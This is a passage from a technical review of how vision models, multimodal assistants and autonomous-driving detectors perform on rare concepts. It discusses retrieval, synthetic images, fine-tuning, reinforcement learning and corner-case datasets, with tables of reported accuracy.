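If the classes are known in advance, there is no need to retrain the whole model. Parashar and colleagues developed REAL-Linear, which returns to the original training data for pictures of those classes:

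1. Search the captions for each class name and its synonyms.
2. Rank the matching captions by how close their text embeddings are to those of the class's names, and download the top 500 pictures.
3. Train a linear classifier on the picture embeddings and the class-name embeddings, leaving the CLIP model itself unchanged.
4. Add the new classifier's weights to those of the zero-shot classifier.

For ImageNet, the search took six hours and the training took two minutes on one GPU. The table shows accuracy before and after for ViT-B/32 models. The tail is again the rarest 20% of classes in each test.

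| Model's data | Tests | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ImageNet | 64.8 → 67.8% | 55.2 → 58.9% |
| LAION-400M | Average of nine | 65.7 → 72.5% | 52.5 → 56.0% |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet | 68.0 → 69.8% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| LAION-2B | Average of nine | 68.6 → 76.2% | 58.4 → 63.6% |

REAL-Linear improved both head and tail, but the head gained more across the nine tests, so the gap widened. With LAION-400M, simply using more frequent names in the prompts had helped the tail slightly more, with a gain of 4.4 points.

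This is probably because the search cannot find 500 good pictures of a rare class in a collection that does not contain them. With LAION-400M, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on the rarest aircraft but by 15.5 points on the others. With the larger LAION-2B, accuracy on the rarest aircraft rose by 14.0 points. Satellite pictures are so scarce in both collections that accuracy on the rarest satellite classes fell by 4.7 points with LAION-400M and 16.1 points with LAION-2B.

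The class names in step 3 matter because retrieved pictures often differ from the test pictures. When Parashar and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures alone, average accuracy was 62.4%, slightly lower than without any retrieval. Adding the class names raised it to 68.5%. The number of pictures mattered less, with 100 per class giving 67.6%.

### Hard photographs of familiar classes

Retrieval helped little on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen because an ImageNet classifier had misclassified them. Parashar and colleagues compared REAL-Linear with REACT, an earlier method that retrieves 10,000 pictures per class and retrains a large part of the model.

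| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.9% | 21.7% | 49.4% |
| REAL-Linear | 65.9% | 22.7% | 50.9% |
| REACT, retraining the picture encoder | 65.7% | 20.3% | 54.8% |

REAL-Linear gained three points on ImageNet but only one on ImageNet-A, where it still got more than three-quarters of the pictures wrong. The gain may have been smaller on ImageNet-A because REAL-Linear, like REACT, looks for pictures that closely match the class name. Such a search mostly returns typical views, while ImageNet-A contains unusual ones. Adding 500 ordinary pictures of a class raises its concept frequency but may not add any examples of the setting that causes the error. REAL-Linear also leaves the embeddings unchanged, but that cannot fully explain the result, because REACT changed them and did worse.

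DynamiCS did much better than REAL-Linear on these photographs, though the comparison is loose because the networks and the amounts of training differ. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-A over random sampling from 21.6% to 28.9% with LAION-400M and from 23.0% to 30.4% with DataComp. DynamiCS groups pictures by appearance, so a small cluster can contain either a rare object or a common object in an uncommon setting. Resampling by appearance could therefore help with rare subpopulations that a search by name would miss.

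### Generated pictures

An image generator can draw any number of pictures of a rare concept, possibly including views that nobody has photographed, but it too learned what things look like from web pictures. Parashar and colleagues prompted SD-XL to draw a random sample of the rare concepts in their tests, and it failed on all of them. The name used in the prompt can cause such failures. For example, SD-XL drew a thorn apple correctly when the prompt called it a "datura".

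Even for ordinary classes, generated pictures are a poor substitute for photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers trained on pictures of ImageNet classes from different sources.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
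| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Several newer generators did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. The classifiers did not simply fail to train, because they recognised new pictures from the same generator very well (last column). The generated classes were apparently too easy to tell apart. If a generator draws nearly the same clean, typical view each time, a thousand of its pictures may be little more useful than one picture repeated. These scores cover all the classes together, so the results for rare classes could be better or worse.

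Mixing generated and real pictures works better, but *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) notes that accuracy falls if the generated share is too large, so the number of real pictures needed grows with the number of generated ones. This is a serious drawback for concepts that have few real pictures.

Because generated data can have a long tail too, *SynthCLIP* (2024) applies MetaCLIP's balancing to its generated captions before turning them into pictures.

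The fairest way to judge generated training pictures is to compare them with real ones retrieved from the generator's own training data, because a generator can only pass on what it learned from that data. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with real ones retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection used to train it. Fine-tuning on the retrieved pictures worked as well or better on every task, partly because the generated ones contained visual flaws and wrong details. Generated pictures might be more useful for a class with only a few dozen pictures in the collection, since there are soon no more real ones to retrieve. To test this, researchers could add either generated pictures or repeats of the real ones to the training data for such classes, and compare the resulting models on new photographs.

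## Rare concepts in multimodal assistants

A *multimodal assistant* is a language model that accepts pictures and answers in text. It usually has three parts. A picture encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model, turns the picture into embeddings. A smaller network, the *connector*, converts the embeddings into the form the language model uses for input words. The language model then writes the answer.

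An assistant can inherit the weaknesses of its image encoder. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's encoder and is also less accurate on concepts that rarely appear together. But the assistant's language model is trained on far more text than captions contain. That text may include descriptions of night snakes that help the model name one, or it may bias the model towards snakes that people write about more often.

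Rarity could cause an error in any of these places:

| Where the error arises | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The embeddings of night snakes and garter snakes look alike | Train a simple classifier on the embeddings |
| Link to the name | The embeddings differ, but the assistant has not connected the difference with the words "night snake" | Compare that classifier with the assistant's answers |
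| Choice of answer | The assistant has learned the link but writes "garter snake", a more common name | Check whether rare things get common names more often than the reverse |

### Comparing embeddings with answers

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested encoders and whole assistants on the same 13 datasets of closely related classes. They tested the encoders by training a *linear probe*, a one-layer classifier, on the embeddings and class labels, and tested the assistants by asking multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

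| Assistant | Pictures | Linear probe | Multiple choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Aircraft from above | 94.8% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Aircraft from above | 96.0% | 71.3% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA | Skin conditions | 81.3% | 41.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary aircraft photographs | 62.1% | 94.8% | 89.6% |

A probe trained on labelled examples could clearly distinguish 27 types of aircraft seen from above using LLaVA's embeddings, yet LLaVA itself often picked the wrong name from a list. LLaVA had no labelled examples, so it mainly lacked the link between appearance and name. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such material in the training data, though they did not count how often it appears.

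They take the opposite result on ordinary aircraft photographs as a sign of weak embeddings. The comparison is less convincing there because the probe had to choose among 100 aircraft, while the multiple-choice questions offered fewer options.

The connector can lose detail too. A probe identified 79.8% of bird pictures from LLaVA's embeddings before the connector and 73.2% after it. One likely reason is that the connector was trained on captions that named things too broadly, such as "bird" for an albatross. Retraining it on captions with exact names raised the figure to 75.1%.

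### Balanced fine-tuning and missing names

LLaVA's accuracy on yes/no questions also varied between bird species, from nearly 90% to about 30%. To find out whether the low-scoring species were simply harder to recognize, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on equal numbers of pictures of each species. The model then did well on all of them, and the researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from uneven training data.

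The experiment shows that LLaVA can learn the species it had recognized poorly, but not that balancing the data caused the improvement, because there was no comparison with fine-tuning on an equally large but uneven set. Some species may also need more pictures than others, and the balanced set may have had enough for all of them.

Yu and colleagues then searched the assistants' training data and found almost none of the species names. They inferred that the differences came largely from the language model. However, before LLaVA's encoder became part of LLaVA, it was trained on CLIP's web data, where some birds were surely more common than others, so the encoder could also be responsible.

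Fine-tuning on specialised pictures can damage other abilities. When Yu and colleagues added this fine-tuning as the last training step for another assistant, InternVL, its accuracy on questions about documents fell from 42.4% to 20.4%. Mixing specialised and general examples in equal parts kept document accuracy at 41.1% without lowering accuracy on birds.

### Frequent and rare fish

For *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) assembled pictures of 17,393 fish species. They called a species rare if they had only one or two pictures of it. Species with few pictures often live in places that are hard to reach or little studied, so they are probably rare on the web too. However, these picture counts don't measure how often a species appears in any assistant's training data.

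| Assistant | Species, frequent | Species, rare | Genus, frequent | Genus, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.2% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 1.2% | 34.2% | 14.1% |

Qwen2.5-VL found rare fish in the picture at least as well as frequent ones, drawing an acceptable box around 95.2% of the rare fish and 91.5% of the frequent ones. It located the eyes of both about equally badly. The gap between rare and frequent species must therefore arise when the model distinguishes or names species.

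A large part of the problem was that the model didn't know the names. Without a picture, Qwen2.5-VL matched only 3.6% of fish species' common names to their scientific names, compared with 40.0% in a set of 200 birds. It also confused lookalikes. When Khan and colleagues showed it a fish and suggested the wrong name, it rejected the name 67.1% of the time if it belonged to a random species, but only 34.8% of the time if it belonged to a similar one. The second figure is hard to interpret because the model also accepted correct names less often in that test.

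Models without a language model also often identify the genus but not the species. *RealBirdID* (2026) reports that BioCLIP 2 named the right genus for 76% of bird pictures and the right species for 41%.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the frequent fish from 6.2% to 37.0%, still below the 43.4% of BEiT, an image classifier. The training set contained no pictures of the rare species, so these results do not show whether fine-tuning could help with them.

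### Emotions and word counts in books

In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as a stand-in for their frequency in training data. They tested assistants on 45 videos of each of 11 emotions and calculated an F1 score for each emotion. The score is high only if a model finds most videos of an emotion and is usually right when it names that emotion.

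Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 on happiness and 0.09 on helplessness. Across the 11 emotions, its scores correlated with English word frequency at 0.79, and Qwen2.5-VL's scores did so at 0.80. The correlations with Chinese word frequency were 0.63 for Gemini and 0.75 for Qwen.

With only 11 emotions, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.94. Books are also a questionable stand-in for captions, because a novelist may write about helplessness at length but few people post a photograph labelled "helplessness". Researchers have measured how well concept frequencies agree between web datasets, but Agarwal and colleagues had no such check for books. Book counts may represent the language model's training text better than the encoder's training images.

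Frequent emotions may also be easier to recognise, since a smile is a clearer sign than anything in a helpless face. Some errors are also unrelated to word frequency. Shuffling the video frames hardly changed the assistants' scores, which suggests that they make little use of how an expression develops. Agarwal and colleagues call the book counts a correlative, non-causal proxy.

The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models are biased toward common answers. They often labelled disappointment as sadness but almost never the reverse. If they confused the two emotions only because they look alike, the errors should go both ways. However, sadness is also the broader term and often describes a disappointed person correctly, which could explain the same pattern. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on equal numbers of videos per emotion spread its answers more evenly across emotions and improved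 its recognition of the rare ones, so the bias is at least partly correctable.

Similarly, text-only language models mixed up rare facts with more popular ones in earlier work cited by *RPDR* (2026). But an assistant that doesn't know a rare name will not always fall back on a common one. According to *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), small assistants can confidently name species that do not exist.

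### Reinforcement learning for rare classes

Balanced fine-tuning is difficult when some classes have only a handful of pictures. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, worked with such data. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on labelled pictures, then applied *reinforcement learning*, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. The model generates eight answers for each picture, and in classification a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training signal for each answer is its *advantage*:

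advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / their standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the picture gives no signal about which answer to prefer.

Frequent classes supply most of the pictures and so most of the signal. TARS compensates by multiplying the advantages for some classes by a weight based on

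tailness = [(average pictures per class / pictures of this class) × error rate]^γ

The error rate comes from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and γ is 0.75 for classification. A class's weight is its tailness divided by the median tailness, with a minimum of 1. For example, if the median class has an average number of pictures and an error rate of 40%, a class with a tenth as many pictures and an error rate of 60% gets a weight of (10 × 0.6 / 0.4)^0.75, or about 7.6.

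The table shows results for the rarest classes, which had fewer than 20 training pictures each, or fewer than five in the bird dataset. The scores are accuracy, except for pests, where the model also had to locate the insects and the score is F1.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | With ordinary reinforcement learning | With TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels | 7.1% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.4% |
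| Damselflies | 8.7% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Birds | 3.7% | 65.8% | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| Crop pests | 0.0% | 23.8% | 23.5% | 27.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved results on the rarest classes in only one of the four datasets. TARS improved them in all four, but some of the tests are very small. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 42 rare squirrel pictures and 69 rare damselfly pictures, so the gains over fine-tuning would be about two pictures each. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, because when Park and colleagues repeated the three classification tests with four kinds of initial fine-tuning, TARS beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the rarest classes all 12 times.

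A simpler remedy, drawing all classes equally often during the initial fine-tuning, gave 54.8% on the rarest squirrels. This was more than TARS achieved after ordinary fine-tuning, and adding TARS raised it to 60.3%. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so all of these gains came from the connector and the language model. As in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the embeddings already contained useful information about many rare classes.

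### What newer assistants recognise

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao et al., 2026) tested assistants in January 2026 on 3,500 questions that require the exact name of something in a picture. Answering "dog" for a Bichon Frise counted as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. The older GPT-4o scored 22.2%.

These scores understate how much the assistants recognise in general, because the test is hard by design. Zhou and colleagues removed every question that five leading models all got right, and some of the other easy ones. On 28% of the remaining questions, all five models had been wrong. Selecting questions by difficulty also makes the test a poor measure of how much rarity matters.

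Models improved quickly during the year. No model reached 50% in January, but LLM Reference, a website that tracks test scores, lists a score of 58.1% observed in May.

Older examples of failure are therefore a poor guide to current assistants. Parashar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, failed to recognise a night snake. Later models name far more things correctly, but the overall WorldVQA scores cannot show whether they would recognise that snake. The fish results for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL also come from older models.

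In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that recognition was still the main weakness of four mid-sized assistants they tested in November. The models, which had 9 to 30 billion parameters, reasoned in text before answering questions such as "When was this tower built?" On average, 76.3% of their errors came from misidentifying what was in the picture. When given the name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they usually knew the fact but had not recognised what was pictured.

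Multimodal assistants could sometimes recognise a rare concept, but not reliably. Min and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in only some attempts, and inserted a telling detail into a failed line of reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points, whereas inserting a general description raised it by 2.1. The details were strong hints, since another model had to be able to guess the answer from them alone. Training the assistants to look for such details themselves improved recognition by only about 2 points.

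### Looking things up

An assistant that can look things up does not need to have memorised every rare thing, but it still has to find the right entry. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and Wikidata. The table groups the system's accuracy by how often people view the Wikipedia page for the thing pictured.

| Monthly page views | Accuracy |
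|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 74.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% |
| Under 100 | 41.2% |

Accuracy falls by about 11 points for each tenfold drop in page views. This resembles the log-linear relation for CLIP, although page views measure popularity rather than training frequency. In a hand check of 1,200 failures, the subject of the picture was missing from the reference collection in 26% of cases, and in another 12% it was there but the search missed it.

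Searching by picture requires much the same recognition as naming what it shows. When Khan and colleagues supplied Qwen2.5-VL with fish descriptions from a simple search, its accuracy on frequent species fell from 6.2% to 4.8%. Combining three image-text models to choose the descriptions raised accuracy to 7.1%. The better search helped much more with fish families, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 46.2%, so it often found the right family but seldom the right species.

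## Rare objects and corner cases in driving data

A self-driving car has no time to look up an unfamiliar object, but it doesn't always need to identify it. A human driver can brake for something large in the lane before recognising it as a sofa. Identification still helps, because a child, unlike a traffic cone, may run into the road. Engineers call a rare or novel object or situation that matters for safety a *corner case*. They disagree about exactly what qualifies, and the definition affects how rare corner cases seem and which images people collect.

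### Four definitions of a corner case

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture may be unpredictable, but it is seldom relevant to driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path does not count either, because the location is not relevant. To measure predictability, the proposed system predicts the next video frame from the previous ones and compares the prediction with the actual frame. It treats only people and vehicles as relevant objects.

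In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) kept this definition and sorted corner cases into five levels, from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pixel | The setting sun blinds the camera; a leaf lands on the windscreen |
| Domain | Heavy snow; a first trip to a country that drives on the left |
| Object | A bear in a residential street; a person on crutches |
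| Scene | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A person steps into the road from behind a parked trailer |

For *CODA*, a dataset of corner cases, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) required each object to be both a risk and novel. An object is a risk if it blocks the car's potential path or is about to. It is novel if it belongs to none of the classes that driving datasets commonly label, or is an unusual example of one of them.

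Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, left risk out and compared each picture with the training data. A picture x with label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. The case is *semantic* if the picture contains something new, and *co-variate* if familiar things look different throughout the picture, as they do in fog. Once people add such pictures to the training data, they stop being corner cases. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an earlier scheme counted traffic jams as anomalies, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams.

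The formula needs interpretation because almost every new photograph differs from all the training photographs. One method that Schmidt and colleagues propose measures how close a photograph's embedding is to those of the training photographs. The result depends on the network that produces the embeddings and on the chosen cut-off.

The definitions give different answers for a stroller crossing the road, a sofa lying in the lane and a pedestrian crossing in fog.

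| Definition | Stroller | Sofa | Pedestrian in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolte and colleagues | If unpredictable, but their system ignores strollers | If unpredictable, but their system ignores sofas | If the pedestrian appears unpredictably |
| Breitenstein and colleagues | Object level, if unfamiliar | Object level if unfamiliar, otherwise scene level | Domain level, if fog is unfamiliar |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If the pedestrian looks unusual enough |
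| Schmidt and colleagues | If the training data lack strollers | If they lack sofas on roads | If they lack fog |

Defining corner cases by near-zero probability covers only things that are absent from the training data and leaves out failures on things that are present but rare. For example, some driving datasets include strollers, but a model trained on them may still miss nearly every stroller.

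### Where rarity and danger come apart

Breitenstein and colleagues divide scenarios by whether the training data covered them and whether a collision is likely. Adding ordinary driving gives four combinations.

| | Covered in training | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Little danger | Ordinary driving | An open railway crossing |
| Danger of collision | Overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane | A person suddenly stepping out in front of the car |

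A model that has never been trained on railway crossings may still handle an open one safely by driving straight on, whereas overtaking a cyclist is dangerous even when the training data contain many examples. Engineers who select only unusual images will therefore collect many harmless ones and miss dangerous situations that are common.

Some dangers are also hard to place in the table. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a person stepping out from behind a trailer as unfamiliar, while Schmidt and colleagues describe a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car as risky but known. The pedestrian may look ordinary once visible, but the car has little time to react. It could reduce the danger by slowing down near parked vehicles before anyone appears, but more pictures of pedestrians would not teach it to do so.

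### How CODA selected its objects

CODA draws on three driving datasets: KITTI from Germany, nuScenes, from which it took pictures of Singapore, and ONCE from China. ONCE has about a million scenes, each a camera picture with a matching *lidar* scan. A lidar sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Li and colleagues used the scans to find possible corner cases without labels:

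1. Remove the points that belong to the ground.
2. Group the remaining points into separate objects.
3. Draw a box around each object in the camera picture, leaving out objects that are very small or far away.
4. Remove buildings, plants and other background with a model that labels every pixel.
5. Remove the objects that an ordinary detector already recognises.

This left about 10% of the scenes. People checked them and kept 1,057, about 0.1% of the original million. For the two smaller datasets, they used existing labels of uncommon objects to select 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. The 1,500 scenes contain 5,937 corner cases in 34 classes.

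Most of these objects are not rare on roads. Over 90% belong to classes outside Li and colleagues' list of common classes, but the majority are traffic cones, barriers and similar objects. Barriers are among the common classes in the standard nuScenes test. Novel objects in CODA are therefore often ones that a dataset's makers did not label, rather than ones that drivers seldom see.

Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on other driving data. The table shows *average recall*, the share of objects that a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how closely its box must fit the object. In the column for all objects, a box counts regardless of the label the detector gives it.

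| Detector | Training data | Test from the same source | CODA, all objects | CODA, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% |

All the detectors had lower recall on CODA than on the original tests, by about 28 to 52 points. The best recall on CODA was 12.8%. Even ORE, which can report objects as "unknown", found few of the objects in CODA.

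Much of this drop comes from missing labels rather than rarity. Detectors are usually trained to treat unlabelled objects as background, so a detector whose training data did not label cones learns to ignore them, however many it is shown. The drop on common classes, which averaged more than 21 points, is better evidence of trouble with unusual examples, because the detectors had labels for those classes. But the last selection step removed objects that a similar detector recognised, so the remaining pictures from ONCE were bound to be hard. The cameras and countries also differed from those in training. CODA is useful for comparing detectors on difficult objects, but its scores do not measure how often a detector misses a rare object in ordinary traffic.

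### Accuracy by class frequency in 3D detection

A *3D detector* names an object and estimates its position and size in space. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) tested such detectors on all the labelled classes in nuScenes, including those the standard test omits or merges. The standard "pedestrian" class, for example, combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers. Most of its examples are adults, so a detector can score well on it while missing nearly every child.

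They called a class common if it had more than 50,000 labelled examples and rare if it had fewer than 5,000. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which in this test is high if a detector finds most objects, places them within a few metres of their true positions and raises few false alarms. In an updated version of the paper, they report that CCF, a 2026 detector, scored 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, scored 0.1 on both children and strollers.

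Objects in rare classes in driving data are often small too, which makes the effect of frequency hard to isolate. Few laser pulses hit a stroller, and Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to recognise one from lidar points alone. Showing the detector rare objects more often and pasting copies of them into other scans helped with classes of intermediate frequency, but not much with the rarest.

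Combining lidar and cameras worked better. Lidar locates objects accurately and camera images make them easier to identify, so Ma and colleagues trained a separate detector for each sensor and merged the results. They could also train the camera detector on other image datasets with more examples of rare classes. The combined system scored an average of 57.0 across all classes, compared with 47.1 for CCF.

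Frequency is not the only problem in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. The paper that introduced it, *Argoverse 2* (2023), reports poor accuracy on strollers, dogs and wheelchairs despite what it calls significant amounts of training data. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives the scores of the detector CenterPoint for each class.

| Class | Average precision |
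|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 67.6 |
| Pedestrian | 46.5 |
| Bollard | 40.1 |
| School bus | 25.8 |
| Large vehicle | 3.9 |
| Dog | 3.9 |
| Stroller | 0.5 |
| Wheelchair | 0.5 |

Size alone cannot explain these scores, because the detector did far better on bollards than on large vehicles. "Large vehicle" may be a vague class, and bollards neither move nor vary much. Distance probably also matters. CenterPoint averaged 22.0 over all 26 classes in a test that extended to 200 metres, whereas *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports averages of 44.0 to 48.4 for its detectors within 50 metres. The detectors and their training also differed, so this comparison is only rough.

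### Finding rare scenarios in millions of miles

Detection tests measure how well a system finds individual objects, but a driving system also has to decide what to do about them. To test this, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, a company that runs self-driving taxis, built *WOD-E2E*. They defined 11 categories of scenario, including construction, debris, cyclists and vehicles that cut in. The rules for each category used information Waymo's software had already extracted from the recordings, such as nearby objects' positions and predicted movements. They also used Gemini to search for particular rare objects.

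In one set of recordings, the search reduced the data as follows:

| Stage | Miles | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After the automatic search | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

The selected scenarios therefore made up about one mile in 3,100. This figure measures how often recordings fit Waymo's criteria, which include busy junctions and awkward overtaking as well as strange objects. The search may also have missed some of the most important cases. If Waymo's software had overlooked an object entirely, a rule about that object could not have selected the scene, though Gemini might still have done so.

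The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Some conditions are scarce even in this selection. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,492 of the segments for *AnchorReasoning* and found fog in only 1.5% of frames. If the share is similar by segment, about 37 of the labelled segments show fog, and fewer would show a pedestrian crossing the road in fog.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) describe the KITScenes LongTail dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They ranked conditions and manoeuvres by their frequency in nuScenes, added up the shares from the most frequent type down until they reached 80%, and treated the rest as the long tail. Daytime driving makes up about 88% of nuScenes, so night driving counts as rare. They also included road closures, accidents, bad weather and construction zones.

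For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) required that something unusual make the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lane. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10. Experts then checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them.

| Dataset | What counts as rare | Size |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Fits one of 11 categories and passes human review | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds |
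| KITScenes LongTail | Falls outside the most common 80% of nuScenes, or belongs to a chosen type such as an accident | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds |
| nuReasoning | Something unusual changes how the car drives | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds |

The term "long tail" covers very different frequencies. Night driving makes up about 12% of nuScenes, about 400 times the 0.03% of miles selected for WOD-E2E. Night driving is common on real roads, but a model trained mostly on daytime images may still do badly at night.

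The rule for nuReasoning excludes harmless oddities more effectively than the other rules. A stroller on the pavement would not qualify, but one that made the car brake would. The rule could also exclude some serious failures, because a car that never noticed an object would not have changed its behaviour. Experts might not recognise such a clip as important unless the car nearly hit something.

### How current models handle rare scenarios

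WOD-E2E scores a model's planned path against three paths that people have rated from 0 to 10. If the plan stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score. Beyond the allowed distance, the score is

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. The scoring method takes the best match after three seconds and after five, averages the two, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

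This minimum can give two bad plans the same score even when one is much worse. A plan already falls to 4 if it is 1.4 times the allowed distance from a perfect path at both three and five seconds. At higher speeds, that means straying sideways by 1.4 metres at three seconds and 2.5 metres at five. A plan that leads to a crash could also score 4.

In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, training on rare scenarios raised a baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras and combining several attempts raised it to 7.39. The best model they list, Poutine, scored 7.99.

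Scores on KITScenes LongTail were lower, but they use a different scale, on which 10 means driving like an expert, 7 means driving at the wrong speed, 4 means ignoring the route instruction, and 0 means a crash.

| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model that reasons in text | 5.06 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General assistant | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General assistant | 4.05 |
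| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General assistant | 3.57 |
| UniAD | Driving model without text reasoning | 3.29 |

The general assistants had only the front camera, while the driving models had cameras all around the car, so the test does not compare their reasoning on equal terms.

Wagner and colleagues argue that decision-making, rather than perception, has long been the main obstacle in rare scenarios. They found that models often described a sensible action and then planned a different one. When the two conflicted and their scores differed, the described action scored higher 85% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 38% of the time for Alpamayo 2.

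This is good evidence that several models do not carry out their own best plans, but it doesn't show that recognition is solved. The scenarios are mostly night driving, construction zones, bad weather and unusual manoeuvres, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects. In nuReasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an object's position accurately enough in only 2.4% of the questions that asked for coordinates. That inaccuracy would matter in a system that relied on an assistant to locate objects, but a car with lidar does not need one for that.

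Training on rare scenarios helped more in nuReasoning than in WOD-E2E. The model nuVLA scored 52.6 out of 100 on the planning test after training on NAVSIM, a more ordinary driving dataset, and 65.0 after training on nuReasoning. Some of this gain probably came from training on data with the same cameras and locations as the test. The score rose to 73.1 when the training also included explanations of the scene, the decision and its alternatives.

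Huang, Liu and colleagues also limited construction zones, the most common type of scenario, to 20% of the training data, and the score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. This drop doesn't necessarily count against rebalancing, because the limit also made the training set smaller and the test set still contained many construction zones.

Bao and colleagues instead had people mark up to five things in each frame that should affect the car's decision. Training eight models on these labels and the reasons for each decision raised their scores on the WOD-E2E scale by 1.66 points on average. Identifying the relevant objects may therefore be a substantial part of the difficulty, although the experiment also trained the models on how to respond.

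### Forgetting rare objects after training on driving data

Developers adapt general assistants for driving partly because they have learned about many things that are missing from driving data. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adaptation can damage this knowledge.

They began with about 200,000 driving scenes and used a language model to list the elements in each description, such as a police officer or geese. The rarity of element e was

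r(e) = log[(N + α) / (n + α)]

where N is the number of pictures, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that keeps the score finite when n is zero. With natural logarithms and a negligible α, an element in 20 of 200,000 pictures scores 9.2, and one in half of the pictures scores 0.7. Mao and colleagues added up the scores in each picture and adjusted the total so that a long list of common objects would not make a picture seem rare. They took the top 1.25%, about 2,500 pictures, and chose 1,000 by hand.

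They then asked models to name the noteworthy objects in each picture. A language model compared the answers with the correct list and gave 1 point for a clear mention, half a point for a vague one and nothing for an omission. The table compares general models with driving models built from them. The last column shows scores on questions about traffic and driving decisions.

| General model | Driving model | Objects, before and after | Share kept | Traffic questions, before and after |
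|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | RecogDrive-8B | 55.2 → 41.3 | 75% | 42.4 → 45.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | RecogDrive-2B | 50.8 → 36.1 | 71% | 31.5 → 42.2 |
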